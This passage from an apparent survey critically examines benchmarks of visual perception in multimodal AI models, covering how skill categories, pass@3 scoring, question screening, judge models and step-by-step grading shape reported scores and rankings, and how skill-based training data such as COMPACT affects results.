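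Suppose a model misreads the one-dollar tag on the luxury handbag as a thousand dollars, then calls the price plausible. The wrong answer followed from the misread number, so the failure counts as a reading error rather than an error in price judgement. But the same model might have misjudged the price even with the right number, and a record of first errors wouldn't show that.

A list made this way can only include skills that the 42 benchmarks test and that leading models still get wrong. It can also mix abilities with errors. One of the ten skills is hallucination, which usually means reporting something that isn't there. If a model reports a dog on an empty sofa, it may have mistaken a cushion for a dog, or it may have expected a dog because sofas often have one. A low hallucination score doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

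### Questions that people can answer

For HumanSightBench, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, drew up seven categories of perception containing 21 ability groups, then collected pictures to fit them. (Some of the abilities came from observed model failures, so the two methods overlap a little.) Every question had to pass five checks:

1. The wording is clear.
2. There is only one right answer.
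3. The picture alone supports that answer, without outside knowledge.
4. Three adults who haven't seen any model's answer all solve it independently.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text without the picture.

The reviewers had 60 seconds per question and could zoom in. If any reviewer failed a question, the team usually rewrote or dropped it, but could keep it after a further review if the failure looked like an isolated slip. The finished test has 2,876 questions.

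The fifth check would have caught the sample question in CrossCheck-Bench where the listing's title gives away the brand. But none of the five checks verifies that a question tests the skill it is filed under. Two groups in different categories even share the name "basic recognition".

It is also hard to see how one published example passed the fourth check. The question is how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Unless the layout offers a shortcut, a person would have to count nearly two rings a second to finish in time. Under Su and colleagues' own rules, questions that need extensive manual counting should be simplified, rewritten or removed.

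### Similar totals, different skills

The PerceptionBench leaderboard had 16 models on September 21, 2026 (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 59.7%, and GLM-4.6V, an older open model, was last with 32.5%. The table shows the leader and two models with nearly equal totals. Its last column is recomputed from all 16 models.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Seed 2.1 Pro | Mean of 16 models |
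|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual relations | 69.7 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 53.2 |
| Counting | 62.4 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
| Attributes | 62.1 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Depth and 3D perception | 55.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Localisation | 76.7 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Comparison | 67.0 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-grained recognition | 55.9 | 47.2 | 56.6 | 44.3 |
| Contextual integration | 60.0 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 48.5 |
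| Reading text | 54.9 | 56.5 | 66.7 | 52.4 |
| Hallucination | 26.9 | 34.7 | 49.8 | 36.7 |
| Overall | 59.7 | 55.8 | 55.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.5 and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro are less than a point apart overall, but GPT-5.5 is 16 points ahead on localisation, while Seed is 15 points ahead on hallucination and 10 ahead on reading text. Some of the scores that Yao and colleagues give to two decimal places imply that each skill has 255 to 330 questions. With that many questions, a gap of four or five points could be luck, but a gap of 15 almost certainly isn't.

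GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest total and the highest localisation score, but it ties for the lowest hallucination score with two other models, including last-placed GLM-4.6V. This contrast is visible because PerceptionBench uses separate questions for each skill. SpaCE-10's overlapping averages would have largely hidden it.

Nine of the ten skill averages lie between 44% and 53%. Models may be about equally good at these nine skills, or the averages may be similar because the question writers aimed for similar difficulty in every group. If the question writers did so, it would make little sense to rank the nine skills by how well models have mastered them.

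On HumanSightBench, eight models scored between 24.0% (GLM-4.6V again) and 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came second with 63.9%. Astra was far better at recognising grids (92.6% to Qwen's 63.0%), while Qwen was better at recognising characters (66.9% to Astra's 53.9%).

The HumanSightBench total mostly reflects text, shapes and charts, which make up 71% of the questions. If all seven categories counted equally, Astra's lead over Qwen would grow from 1.7 points to 4.8. Some categories are too small to measure a model reliably. Three have only ten questions each, so one more right answer raises a model's score in that category by ten points.

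Both sets of results omit some leading models of late 2026. PerceptionBench's September leaderboard has no GPT-6 model, and HumanSightBench's November results include no Claude or Gemini model. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* gives the same PerceptionBench scores as the leaderboard for the five models it compares. Moonshot's own model is second on PerceptionBench, and ByteDance's Seed Evolving is third on HumanSightBench.

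### Right once or right every time

HumanSightBench gives each model three tries at a question and counts the question as solved if at least one answer is right (pass@3). MMBench instead required a model to be right every time.

Astra's 65.6% therefore says little about how often a single answer is right. If Astra always gives the same answer to the same question, it is right 65.6% of the time on one try and also gets all three right on 65.6% of questions. Now suppose instead that it has the same chance p of success on every try at every question. Then

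1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656,

which makes p about 0.30. The chance of getting all three right is then 0.30³, or less than 3%. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, but the published scores can't show where.

Three tries also make guessing much more likely to succeed. One sample question asks in which direction a cartoon fox is looking, with five possible answers. A model that guessed at random on each try would pass 49% of the time, since 1 − 0.8³ is 0.488. The four models whose answers Su and colleagues show all said "toward the observer" three times and failed. On questions like this, random guessing would score higher than a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

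The other examples include both consistent and varying errors. Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 when asked to count the 106 rings. The four models answered "Grito", Spanish for a shout, all twelve times when asked to copy the text in a speech bubble, which reads "cirto". They may have seen the letters correctly but fixed what looked like a spelling mistake. HumanSightBench would record that as a reading failure, but PerceptionBench could equally count it as a hallucination. Su and colleagues don't claim to know how common such cases are.

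Results on scientific images show that consistency can matter more than getting a question right once. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models three tries at each of 161 tasks, with tools for running code and inspecting images. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 tasks, and Astra on 101. Artificial Analysis reports that models solve similar numbers of tasks, but that the top scorers are far more consistent. That difference matters to anyone who relies on a single answer, but pass@3 doesn't show it, because it counts a task as solved if any of the three tries is right.

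### Questions chosen because models fail them

After the five checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered too well. This keeps the test difficult, but it means that a score isn't an absolute measure of perception. They don't say which models they used, where they set the threshold, or how many questions they removed.

Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 counting questions correctly, and 60 of the 100 questions each model gets wrong are the same. If the designers then drop every question that A solves, A scores 0% on the remaining 100 and B scores 40%. The final test suggests that A can't count at all and that B is much better, even though they did equally well on the original questions.

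PerceptionBench also depends on current models' failures, since Lin and colleagues took its skills from the errors of leading models. The list excludes anything those models no longer got wrong. No model reaches 60%, which therefore means that models still get many visual questions wrong and that Lin and colleagues were good at finding such questions, not that models misperceive two fifths of what they see.

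Selection could also affect the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, by 17 points on PerceptionBench but was five points behind it on HumanSightBench. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models Su and colleagues used for screening, its score would be too low for the same reason as model A's. It scored 28 points below its successor Astra, and screening might account for part of that gap too.

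Some of the reversal can be explained by the different mix of skills in the two benchmarks. Reading text makes up 46% of HumanSightBench but only 8.5% of PerceptionBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker at reading than at most other skills. If HumanSightBench's seven categories counted equally, Kimi's lead would shrink from five points to about one. That would still be far from the result on PerceptionBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 17 points.

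In an earlier round of HumanSightBench testing, no model solved 461 of the questions in any of its three tries. These include 62% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues treat such shared failures as stronger evidence of a common limitation than errors by one model. That is reasonable for the individual questions, but the percentage depends on the screening, because removing questions that models can solve raises the share that none can solve, even if the models stay the same.

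Selection also favours people, because a question stays in HumanSightBench only if people can solve it. This makes humans look close to perfect by construction. Su and colleagues sensibly don't report a human score, but their test could still give the impression that people would get 100%, which new people probably wouldn't. If each reviewer makes a random mistake on one question in ten, three reviewers will all solve a question 73% of the time, and a fourth person will still get one in ten of the questions that pass wrong.

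The failures still matter, because a person getting help from an AI model has good reason to care that it can't tell where a fox is looking. But as Su and colleagues acknowledge, the scores don't measure how often a model will make such mistakes in everyday use.

### Two tests of counting

Three models appear in both sets of results. The next table compares their scores on the two skills that both benchmarks name. PerceptionBench reports accuracy, while HumanSightBench counts a question as correct if at least one of three answers is right.

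| Skill and benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, PerceptionBench | 62.4 | 45.2 | 31.8 |
| Counting, HumanSightBench | 10.7 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Reading text, PerceptionBench | 54.9 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| Reading text, HumanSightBench | 28.8 | 47.0 | 26.7 |
| All questions, PerceptionBench | 59.7 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| All questions, HumanSightBench | 37.2 | 42.2 | 24.0 |

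GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4% on counting in PerceptionBench but 10.7% in HumanSightBench, where it solved 14 of 131 counting questions. HumanSightBench's scoring is more lenient because it allows more than one try per question, so the real gap is larger. With one try, the model's average accuracy there would be between 3.6% and 10.7%.

The number of objects probably accounts for much of the difference. A model that handles each object correctly 99% of the time will count five objects without a mistake 95% of the time, but 106 objects only 34% of the time, though some mistakes might cancel out. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), which uses 6,000 computer-generated perception problems, found that accuracy falls quickly as the number of objects grows. If HumanSightBench has many crowded pictures and PerceptionBench has few, a model could get very different scores on the two tests even though its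 counting ability is the same.

Some counting questions also need other skills. To count the rings, a model has to find the marked ring, compare its colour with every other ring's, and keep track of the ones that match. Under CrossCheck-Bench's skill table, this would be a composite task involving spatial anchoring and attribute comparison. In SpaCE-10, half of the counting score came from areas instead of objects.

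A model's score also depends on how it receives the picture. HumanSightBench's reviewers could zoom in, but the models had to answer from the image as supplied, though Su and colleagues kept it at its original resolution for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a study that uses PerceptionBench to test the effects of training, Yao and colleagues gave one of their models the original pictures along with close-ups of parts of them. The model scored 52.2% when the close-ups were at their original size and 59.7% when they were enlarged to up to four times their width and height. Enlarging a picture adds no new information, so some failures evidently come from details too small for the model to use.

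The model has only 27 billion parameters, yet its 59.7% equals the top score on the leaderboard, held by GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the leaderboard may use different settings. Still, a developer who saw the model score 46.6% before training and without close-ups might reasonably conclude that its perception was much weaker than it turned out to be.

Harder questions alone can't explain the results for reading text. They should lower every model's score, but Kimi K2.6 did better on HumanSightBench than on PerceptionBench while GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse. The biggest difference is on HumanSightBench's 484 character-recognition questions, where Kimi scored 58.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%. Having three tries could have helped Kimi more if its answers vary more. The screening could also matter, and so could the script if many of the characters are Chinese. Su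 and colleagues have released the questions, so other researchers could at least check which scripts appear in them.

"Grounding" usually means linking words to the right part of a picture, which is close to what PerceptionBench calls localisation. In HumanSightBench, however, 131 of the 164 questions in the grounding category are the counting questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 11.6% in that category therefore doesn't show that it can't locate things, and it has the best localisation score on PerceptionBench, 76.7%.

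Grounding is the lowest-scoring category for all eight models, and Su and colleagues describe it as a consistent bottleneck. The bottleneck is specifically counting, which the category's name doesn't indicate. GLM-4.6V solved 48.5% of the category's other 33 questions, which are about abstract concepts, and this was its best result in any of the 21 groups.

*Evaluating and Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models in Perception Ability Lens* (2024) had already found this problem with shared names. It compared three benchmarks that tested an ability with the same name, and the best and worst models differed on each. To address this, it pooled questions from 11 benchmarks, with more than 1,000 for each of six abilities. A pooled counting score depends less on how one team defines counting, but it combines easy and hard questions, so it can't show at what difficulty a model starts to fail.

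A more useful report would give counting accuracy separately for, say, up to 10 objects, 11 to 30, and more than 30, with the same number of tries for every model. If GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on both benchmarks in each range, they probably measure the same skill with different numbers of objects. If it still did much worse on HumanSightBench, the next things to check would be colour matching, picture size and the screening.

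## LENS and step-by-step grading: finding the failing skill within one problem

A model might read clear price tags well but fail to add up a bill from a photograph of a crowded menu. If a benchmark uses price tags to test perception and menus to test reasoning, the drop in accuracy may come from the crowding rather than the arithmetic. Asking both kinds of question about the same picture rules out differences between pictures as the cause. Another approach is to grade each step of the model's written reasoning.

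### Eight tasks on every photograph

*LENS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 photographs collected from social media and over 60,000 questions about them, written by more than 50 annotators. Every photograph has labels for all eight tasks. Yao and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR 2026, but most of the 16 models they tested date from December 2024 to April 2025.

The means below are recomputed from the published results. Five models have no scores for detection and grounding, so the means for those tasks cover the other eleven.

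| Level | Task | What the model does | Mean | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Counting | Count the objects that fit a description | 55.4 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Perception | Detection | Draw a box around each object and name it | 36.9 | 47.4 | 43.5 |
| Perception | Existence | Say whether a described object is present | 79.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Understanding | Relations | Say how two objects are related | 68.2 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
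| Understanding | Grounding | Draw a box around what a phrase describes | 30.5 | 25.6 | 45.0 |
| Understanding | Text reading | Read the text in a given region | 49.7 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | Spatial relationships | Work out how objects lie in 3D space | 45.5 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Reasoning | Scene knowledge | Combine the scene with outside knowledge | 50.4 | 59.3 | 54.8 |

On the six tasks that LENS scores by plain accuracy, the models average 67% on perception, 59% on understanding and 48% on reasoning. All three levels use the same photographs, but the tasks themselves aren't comparable. Existence is a yes/no task, and correcting it for guessing lowers its mean from 79% to 58%. This reduces the perception average to 57%, slightly below understanding. The two lowest scores in the table are for drawing boxes, which belongs to perception and understanding rather than reasoning.

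### Does better perception bring better reasoning?

Yao and colleagues report that models with high scores on one task tend to have high scores on others. Counting scores, for example, correlate with relations scores at 0.73 and with text-reading scores at 0.77. They conclude that good perception contributes directly to understanding, which supports reasoning. But the correlations could also arise because larger or better-trained models improve at several skills at once, without one skill helping another. The reasoning model QVQ-Max is an exception to the pattern, ranking 13th of 16 at counting but second at scene knowledge.

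These correlations also don't use the shared photographs. They compare models' total scores, which a benchmark with separate pictures for each task could also provide.

Yao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B correct answers to lower-level questions about a photograph, then asked it a scene-knowledge question about the same photograph. This experiment is close to the test that CrossCheck-Bench lacked.

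| Correct answers supplied | Accuracy on scene knowledge |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Relations | 38.0 |
| Existence | 39.2 |
| Counting | 39.5 |
| Text reading | 41.4 |
| All four | 41.9 |

Even with all four kinds of help, the model failed 58% of the questions. In another method in the paper, the model writes roles for several experts and answers as them. This raised accuracy to 43.2% without supplying any facts.

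Perception may still be important, because the supplied facts may have been irrelevant to the question, and the prompt included a warning about this. In one failure that Yao and colleagues describe, a model had to calculate the cost of some food from a menu. It did the arithmetic correctly but misread the price of a beef bun, and answered 5.5 yuan instead of 7.5. Supplying correct answers about other signs in the photograph would not have prevented this error.

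### Accuracy when perception succeeds and when it fails

The most informative use of shared pictures is to split the reasoning results by whether the model also answered the perception question correctly. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 menu photographs with two questions about each. One asks for the price of the beef bun, and the other asks for the total cost of an order that includes it.

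| | Total right | Total wrong | Accuracy on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price read correctly (700 menus) | 420 | 280 | 60% |
| Price misread (300 menus) | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| All menus | 450 | 550 | 45% |

The scores by level would be 70% for perception and 45% for reasoning. The split also shows that the model had read the bun's price correctly in 280 of the 550 failures, so it must have gone wrong elsewhere in those cases, perhaps on another price or in the addition.

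Better reading would not fix all of the other 270 failures either. If the misread menus are otherwise like the rest, the model would get 60% of them right if it read the price correctly, or 180 instead of 30. Its accuracy on all menus would rise from 45% to 60%, and 120 of the 270 failures would remain.

Suppose the perception question had asked for the restaurant's name. The model might still score 70% on perception and 45% on the totals, but get 45% of the totals right both when it read the name correctly and when it didn't. The scores by level would be the same as before, even though reading the name doesn't affect the total.

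The 15-point gain in the first example is probably an overestimate. Menus with misread prices are likely to have smaller print and more items, which also makes the total harder to work out. Using the same pictures at every level removes differences between the levels, but the pictures a model fails on can still differ from those it succeeds on. To measure the gain properly, researchers would have to supply the correct prices for the misread menus and ask for the total again.

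The real equivalents in Wang and colleagues' chart experiment were 79% when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had passed both separate tests and about 23% otherwise.

The comparison works best if the easy questions cover exactly what the hard one needs. For *We-Math* (2024), experts split each multi-step visual maths problem into one-step problems, one for each concept. That takes far more work than labelling photographs for a fixed set of tasks.

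A model can misperceive an image and still answer the hard question correctly. *Do You See Me* (2025) pairs a perception question with a reasoning question about the same image and examines the models' written reasoning. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct final answers, 29.0% came with reasoning that contained a perception error, and only 54.8% came with reasoning that had no errors.

### Labelling the steps of an answer

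Step grading looks for the mistake in each answer, whereas a skill table gives the same labels to every failure in a dataset. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,340 questions from eight existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a solution to each question, people corrected it, and every step was labeled as knowledge, perception, reasoning or a combination of these. Identifying the Eiffel Tower in a picture, for example, takes both perception and knowledge. The average solution has about four steps.

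The judge, a text-only model called Qwen3-32B, divides the tested model's reasoning into steps, matches them to the reference solution, and checks the reasoning against a list of requirements for the question. If the reasoning misses a requirement, the judge classifies whether the cause was a hallucination, defined here as a statement that conflicts with known facts, the picture or the tested model's own logic.

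Perception hallucinations were the most common kind. Huang and colleagues write that these hallucinations "rarely lead to wrong answers", but their appendix contradicts this. The next table shows how often answers were wrong, with the first column recomputed from the accuracies in the main results.

| Model | All answers | With perception hallucinations | With reasoning hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
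| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.4 | 48.5 | 80.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 36.9 | 55.6 | 79.4 |
| Seed 1.6 | 36.9 | 59.1 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 37.5 | 64.9 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.9 | 59.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.0 | 60.7 | 81.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.8 | 54.6 | 73.8 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 |

For all eight models, answers with reasoning hallucinations are wrong more often than answers with perception hallucinations, and the difference is statistically significant for five. But roughly half to two thirds of the answers with perception hallucinations are wrong, well above each model's usual error rate.

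*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67.0% of wrong answers to poor perception. This and MM-THEBench's finding can both be true, because MM-THEBench measures how often a hallucination goes with a wrong answer, not the share of wrong answers that come from perception. Suppose a model makes perception mistakes in 200 answers, half of them wrong, and reasoning mistakes in 40 others, 80% of them wrong. Perception then accounts for 100 of the 132 wrong answers, even though a reasoning mistake is more likely to come with a wrong answer.

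Human experts regraded 300 cases to check the judge. Their figure for final-answer accuracy differed from the judge's by less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues describe the differences for steps and hallucinations only as small and consistent. Two graders can still reach similar totals while disagreeing about many individual steps.

A single reference solution is also a narrow standard. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 70.6% of the image questions correctly, but only 23.4% of its steps counted as correct and necessary. Some of the other steps may have been checks, restarts or, as with Tatsuoka's pupils, parts of a different valid method.

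### Criteria tied to the picture

ATOM, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, presented at the ACL conference, uses a judge that can see the picture. The judge first writes its own solution, referring to the relevant parts of the image, and turns it into three to five criteria. Each criterion has a question, a correct answer, a weight and a skill label. The judge then grades a model's response from 1 to 5 on each criterion and calculates

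S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights and s₁, s₂ and so on are the grades.

One of the paper's examples pairs a textbook diagram of biomes with the question of what a boreal forest would become in a warmer, wetter climate. The answer is temperate forest. The criteria and weights below are from the paper, but the two models' grades are invented.

| Criterion | Skill label | Weight | Model A | Model B |
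|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the forest's present climate | Factual knowledge | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Say how the climate changes | Language understanding | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Find the resulting biome | Outcome prediction | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Rule out the other options | Comparative reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Model A interprets the question correctly but picks the wrong biome. Model B guesses the right biome and gets everything else wrong, yet its total score is higher. Xu and colleagues designed ATOM to stop lucky guesses from hiding bad reasoning. The separate grades expose Model B's guess, but the weighted score can still reward it.

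None of the four criteria is labeled as perception, although a model must read the diagram to find the resulting biome. If model A misread the diagram, ATOM would record a reasoning failure.

Xu and colleagues compared ATOM with human rankings on more than 3,000 questions, each with five responses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, ATOM's verdict of win, tie or loss matched the human verdict on 64.3% of pairs of responses. When the same judge gave each response one overall score instead, its verdicts matched on only 50.8%.

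Judge models differ widely in how often they agree with human experts about skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same skill label as the experts 86.3% of the time, GPT-5-mini 58.0% and LLaVA-OneVision-72B 47.4%. A developer who switched judges could get a different diagnosis from the same answers.

ATOM can also help models correct themselves. Xu and colleagues retested five models on questions they had failed. When told only that their answers were wrong, the models solved 5% to 25% of the questions on the second attempt. When also given the questions from the failed criteria, without the answers, they solved 23% to 34%.

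This suggests that the criteria often point to something the model had missed. But they also reveal part of how to solve the problem, and sometimes perhaps the answer. Qwen3-VL-235B's success on "trustworthiness" questions, a category that includes spotting doctored images, rose from 3.4% to 79.3%. A question about signs of tampering may reveal that the image was doctored. A useful control would be to give the model the questions from criteria it had already passed.

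### When every fact has to be right

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a good average from hiding a serious mistake. In it, 25 models described 1,038 detailed images, including documents, charts and app screens. Three leading models wrote and revised reference descriptions, which people then verified. Gemini 3 Pro used these descriptions to draft over 10,000 yes/no checks, which people refined. On average, an image has about four checks for essential facts and six for details that models often get wrong.

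A text-only judge, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the checks. A description that fails any essential check scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the remaining checks that it passes. For example, with four essential facts and six details, a description that gets only one detail wrong scores 83%.

ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite came first with 70.1%, just ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 69.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 55.2% and the older GPT-4o only 12.6%. The results include no GPT-6 models.

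The main finding is that models pass most individual checks but much less often pass all the essential ones for an image. Wei and colleagues call this a "reliability gap" and interpret it as a lack of consistent perception. But the product rule predicts such a gap even if the facts don't interfere with each other. A model that gets each fact right 90% of the time would get four independent facts all right only 66% of the time.

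Wei and colleagues also report that the gap narrows for stronger models, which follows from the same arithmetic. At 98% accuracy on each fact, the model would get all four right 92% of the time, a gap of six points instead of 24. The results would show that models have a particular problem with combining facts only if their success rate on all the essential checks together fell below the product of their success rates on each check.

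The strict score is still useful because an invoice description with one wrong digit may be worthless, but the score doesn't identify the failing skill. A model also fails a check if it omits a fact it perceived correctly. Asking the model directly about the missing fact would distinguish omissions from misperceptions.

To check agreement with people, Wei and colleagues compared their ranking with Vision Arena, where users vote on models' responses. The rankings matched exactly, but only on the five models they had in common, and the comparison didn't test whether people would agree with the individual checks. In a separate trial with three models, GPT-OSS-120B as a judge gave scores about six points lower than GPT-5.5, though both ranked the models in the same order. The top four models on the leaderboard are less than two points apart, so their scores are comparable only if the same judge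 graded them all.

### From an error to its cause

Step grading assumes that the written reasoning produced the answer. This is especially doubtful for GPT-5, o3 and the Gemini models in MM-THEBench, because their developers hide the original reasoning. Huang and colleagues asked these models to write out their steps in the final response and graded those steps. They matched the reference solutions better than other models' reasoning did, perhaps because they were written to explain the answer to a reader and left out false starts.

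Visible reasoning can mislead too, since a model may reach an answer early and then write a justification for it. One way to check is to change a step and let the model continue. If it gives the same total whether the menu price in its reasoning is 2 yuan or 4, that step probably didn't determine the answer.

The judge also limits which errors step grading can find. MM-THEBench's judge isn't given the picture, so it may mistake a correct observation for a hallucination if the reference solution doesn't mention it. ATOM's judge is given the picture, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes overlooks small details when writing its solution. No criterion then tests those details, so a model that also misses them isn't penalized.

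An accurate list of errors doesn't show which one caused the wrong answer. PerceptionBench based its skills on the first error in each failed response, but a model may correct an early error or never use the detail it misread. The last error can be just as misleading. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati et al., 2026) found that after misreading a diagram, models tended to make calculation errors in physics problems and misapply concepts in geometry problems. A grader who looked only at the last error would recommend more practice in arithmetic or theory instead of diagram reading.

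Jaiswal and colleagues gave models corrected captions of the diagrams to find out why they had failed. If a model then solved the problem, the original error was in perception; otherwise, it was in reasoning. Some models solved a large share of the problems they had previously failed. For the beef bun problem, the equivalent test is to tell the model the correct price and see whether it now answers 7.5 yuan.

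## COMPACT and AVA-Bench: using skills to train models and predict performance

If atomic skills are real parts of composite ability, training on them should help with tasks that combine them, and scores on separate skills should predict scores on those tasks. Training on questions that combine several skills helps, but nobody has yet shown that the gains come from the particular skills trained. There is less evidence about prediction, and the best-documented correlation changes a lot when a few models are left out.

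### Ten skills in the training data

Wu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Compositional Tuning*, used a list of skills to write training questions instead of test questions. Their method, COMPACT, uses ten skills: recognising objects, actions, text, colours and shapes; counting; and understanding a scene's setting, its layout, the relative positions of objects and how they interact. A question's complexity, k, is the number of skills needed to answer it. A question about the colour of a car has a k of 2, because the model must recognise the car and its colour. A question about the colour of the object to the left of the car has a k of 3.

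The list leaves out knowledge and mathematics, which need more than the image. Wu and colleagues call the ten skills a practical starting point and don't expect them to cover every multimodal task or to be completely independent.

COMPACT works in four steps:

1. Take an image from LLaVA-665K, an existing set of 665,000 training examples, and draw one, two or three skills at random.
2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash write a question that needs all of them, with a very short answer.
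3. Have the same model check that the question really needs those skills, and drop vague or repetitive questions.
4. Mix 32,000 of the resulting examples with 33,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA-665K, so that the trained model still learns the usual answer formats.

A question needs at least as many skills as were drawn for it. One, two or three skills are drawn equally often, for an average of 2, but Gemini counted an average of 2.89 in the finished questions. The extra skill is often object recognition. The average in LLaVA-665K is 1.95.

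Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on this mixture of 65,000 examples. They compared it with two other versions of the same model, one trained on all of LLaVA-665K and the other on a random 65,000 of its examples.

| Benchmark | Full data | Random 65,000 | COMPACT | COMPACT relative to full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 20.8 | 20.1 | 23.7 | +13.8% |
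| MM-Vet | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.7 | +8.6% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps, web pages) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | +3.4% |
| MMStar (mixed visual questions) | 35.1 | 34.1 | 36.1 | +2.9% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 47.0 | 42.9 | 44.4 | −5.6% |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild (open-ended questions) | 68.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 | −5.8% |
| MME (perception and reasoning) | 1,478 | 1,328 | 1,380 | −6.7% |
| CV-Bench (counting, position, depth) | 60.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | −9.3% |

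COMPACT beats the random sample on all eight benchmarks, which is good evidence that its examples are more useful on average than randomly chosen ones. Its headline result is that it reaches 100.2% of the full data's performance with a tenth of the examples, but this is an average of four gains and four losses. InfoVQA raises the average a lot because its gain of 2.9 points is large relative to the full-data score of 20.8. Without InfoVQA, the average is 98.2%.

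COMPACT did worse than the full data on TextVQA and CV-Bench, even though they test reading, counting and spatial relationships, which are all on its list of skills. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, COMPACT scored 50.0%, compared with 58.0% for the full data, so leaving knowledge off the list probably lowered its score.

### How much comes from combining skills?

Gemini's questions might be better training material for reasons unrelated to k. To test this, Wu and colleagues had Gemini write a set of questions with the same k and mix of skills as LLaVA-665K. In this smaller trial, with 16,000 generated examples, a model trained on a random sample of LLaVA-665K reached 96.3% of full performance, compared with 97.6% for the matched set and 98.8% for COMPACT. They attribute at least half of COMPACT's gain to its higher complexity.

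That half is fragile because COMPACT beats the matched set on only three of the eight benchmarks, and about two thirds of the net difference comes from MM-Vet, where its two-point lead is roughly four of the 218 questions. The matched set also keeps LLaVA-665K's uneven mix of skills, so the gain could come from COMPACT's better balance as well as its higher k.

The experiment that varies k directly is more convincing. Wu and colleagues made five training sets from the same images, with one, two or three skills per question, or a mixture. The set that mixed all three kinds of question did best on MM-Vet and LLaVA-in-the-Wild and second best on MMStar. It also did better on average than the set with three skills in every question, so simple questions seem to be useful alongside complex ones.

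They then sorted the MMStar questions by the number of skills each one needs. Compared with training on one sampled skill at a time, the full mixture changed accuracy by −0.5% on questions that need one skill, +3.6% on those that need two, +22.7% on three and +33.5% on four. This is the pattern to expect if the training teaches models to combine skills. But these are relative changes, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many questions are in each group. In TextVQA, only 2.2% of the questions need three skills and fewer than ten need more, so the largest gains on MMStar may also come from very few questions.

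COMPACT also left out each skill in turn when generating the data. Average performance fell most without scene understanding (5.2%), spatial relationships (4.9%) and text recognition (4.7%), and least without shape (0.7%). These falls are surprisingly large, because COMPACT's whole advantage over random data in the smaller trial is 2.6 points, and eight of the ten omissions lowered performance by more than that. Taken at face value, the results imply that using nine skills would usually be worse than using no skill list. The skills may depend heavily on each other, or results may vary by several points between training runs.

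An average over eight benchmarks is also the wrong measure here. If leaving counting out of the training data lowered scores on counting questions and little else, that would be strong evidence that counting is a separate part of what the model learns. A developer would also know which data to add for a model that counts badly. The small gains in CrossCheck-Bench's fine-tuning trial don't settle whether skills are separate in this way either.

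### Single skills are not enough

Studies on tasks other than image questions suggest that models need to practice both individual skills and combinations of them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first trained language models on either separate skills or composite tasks, with the same number of examples and reasoning steps. It then trained all of them on composite tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The models that started with separate skills did better at every amount of data.

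Models can do very poorly at combining skills if they have not practiced it. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), robot-control models learned single skills and then attempted unseen tasks that combined them. One model, Pi0.5, scored 83.3% on the single skills with one type of robot but completed only 15.8% of the combined tasks. If the first figure is a success rate, the product rule would predict a result this low only for tasks that combine about ten skills.

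Gaps in the skill list also matter. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, training on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that also needed a skill the model had not been trained on.

### Training on one skill and measuring ten

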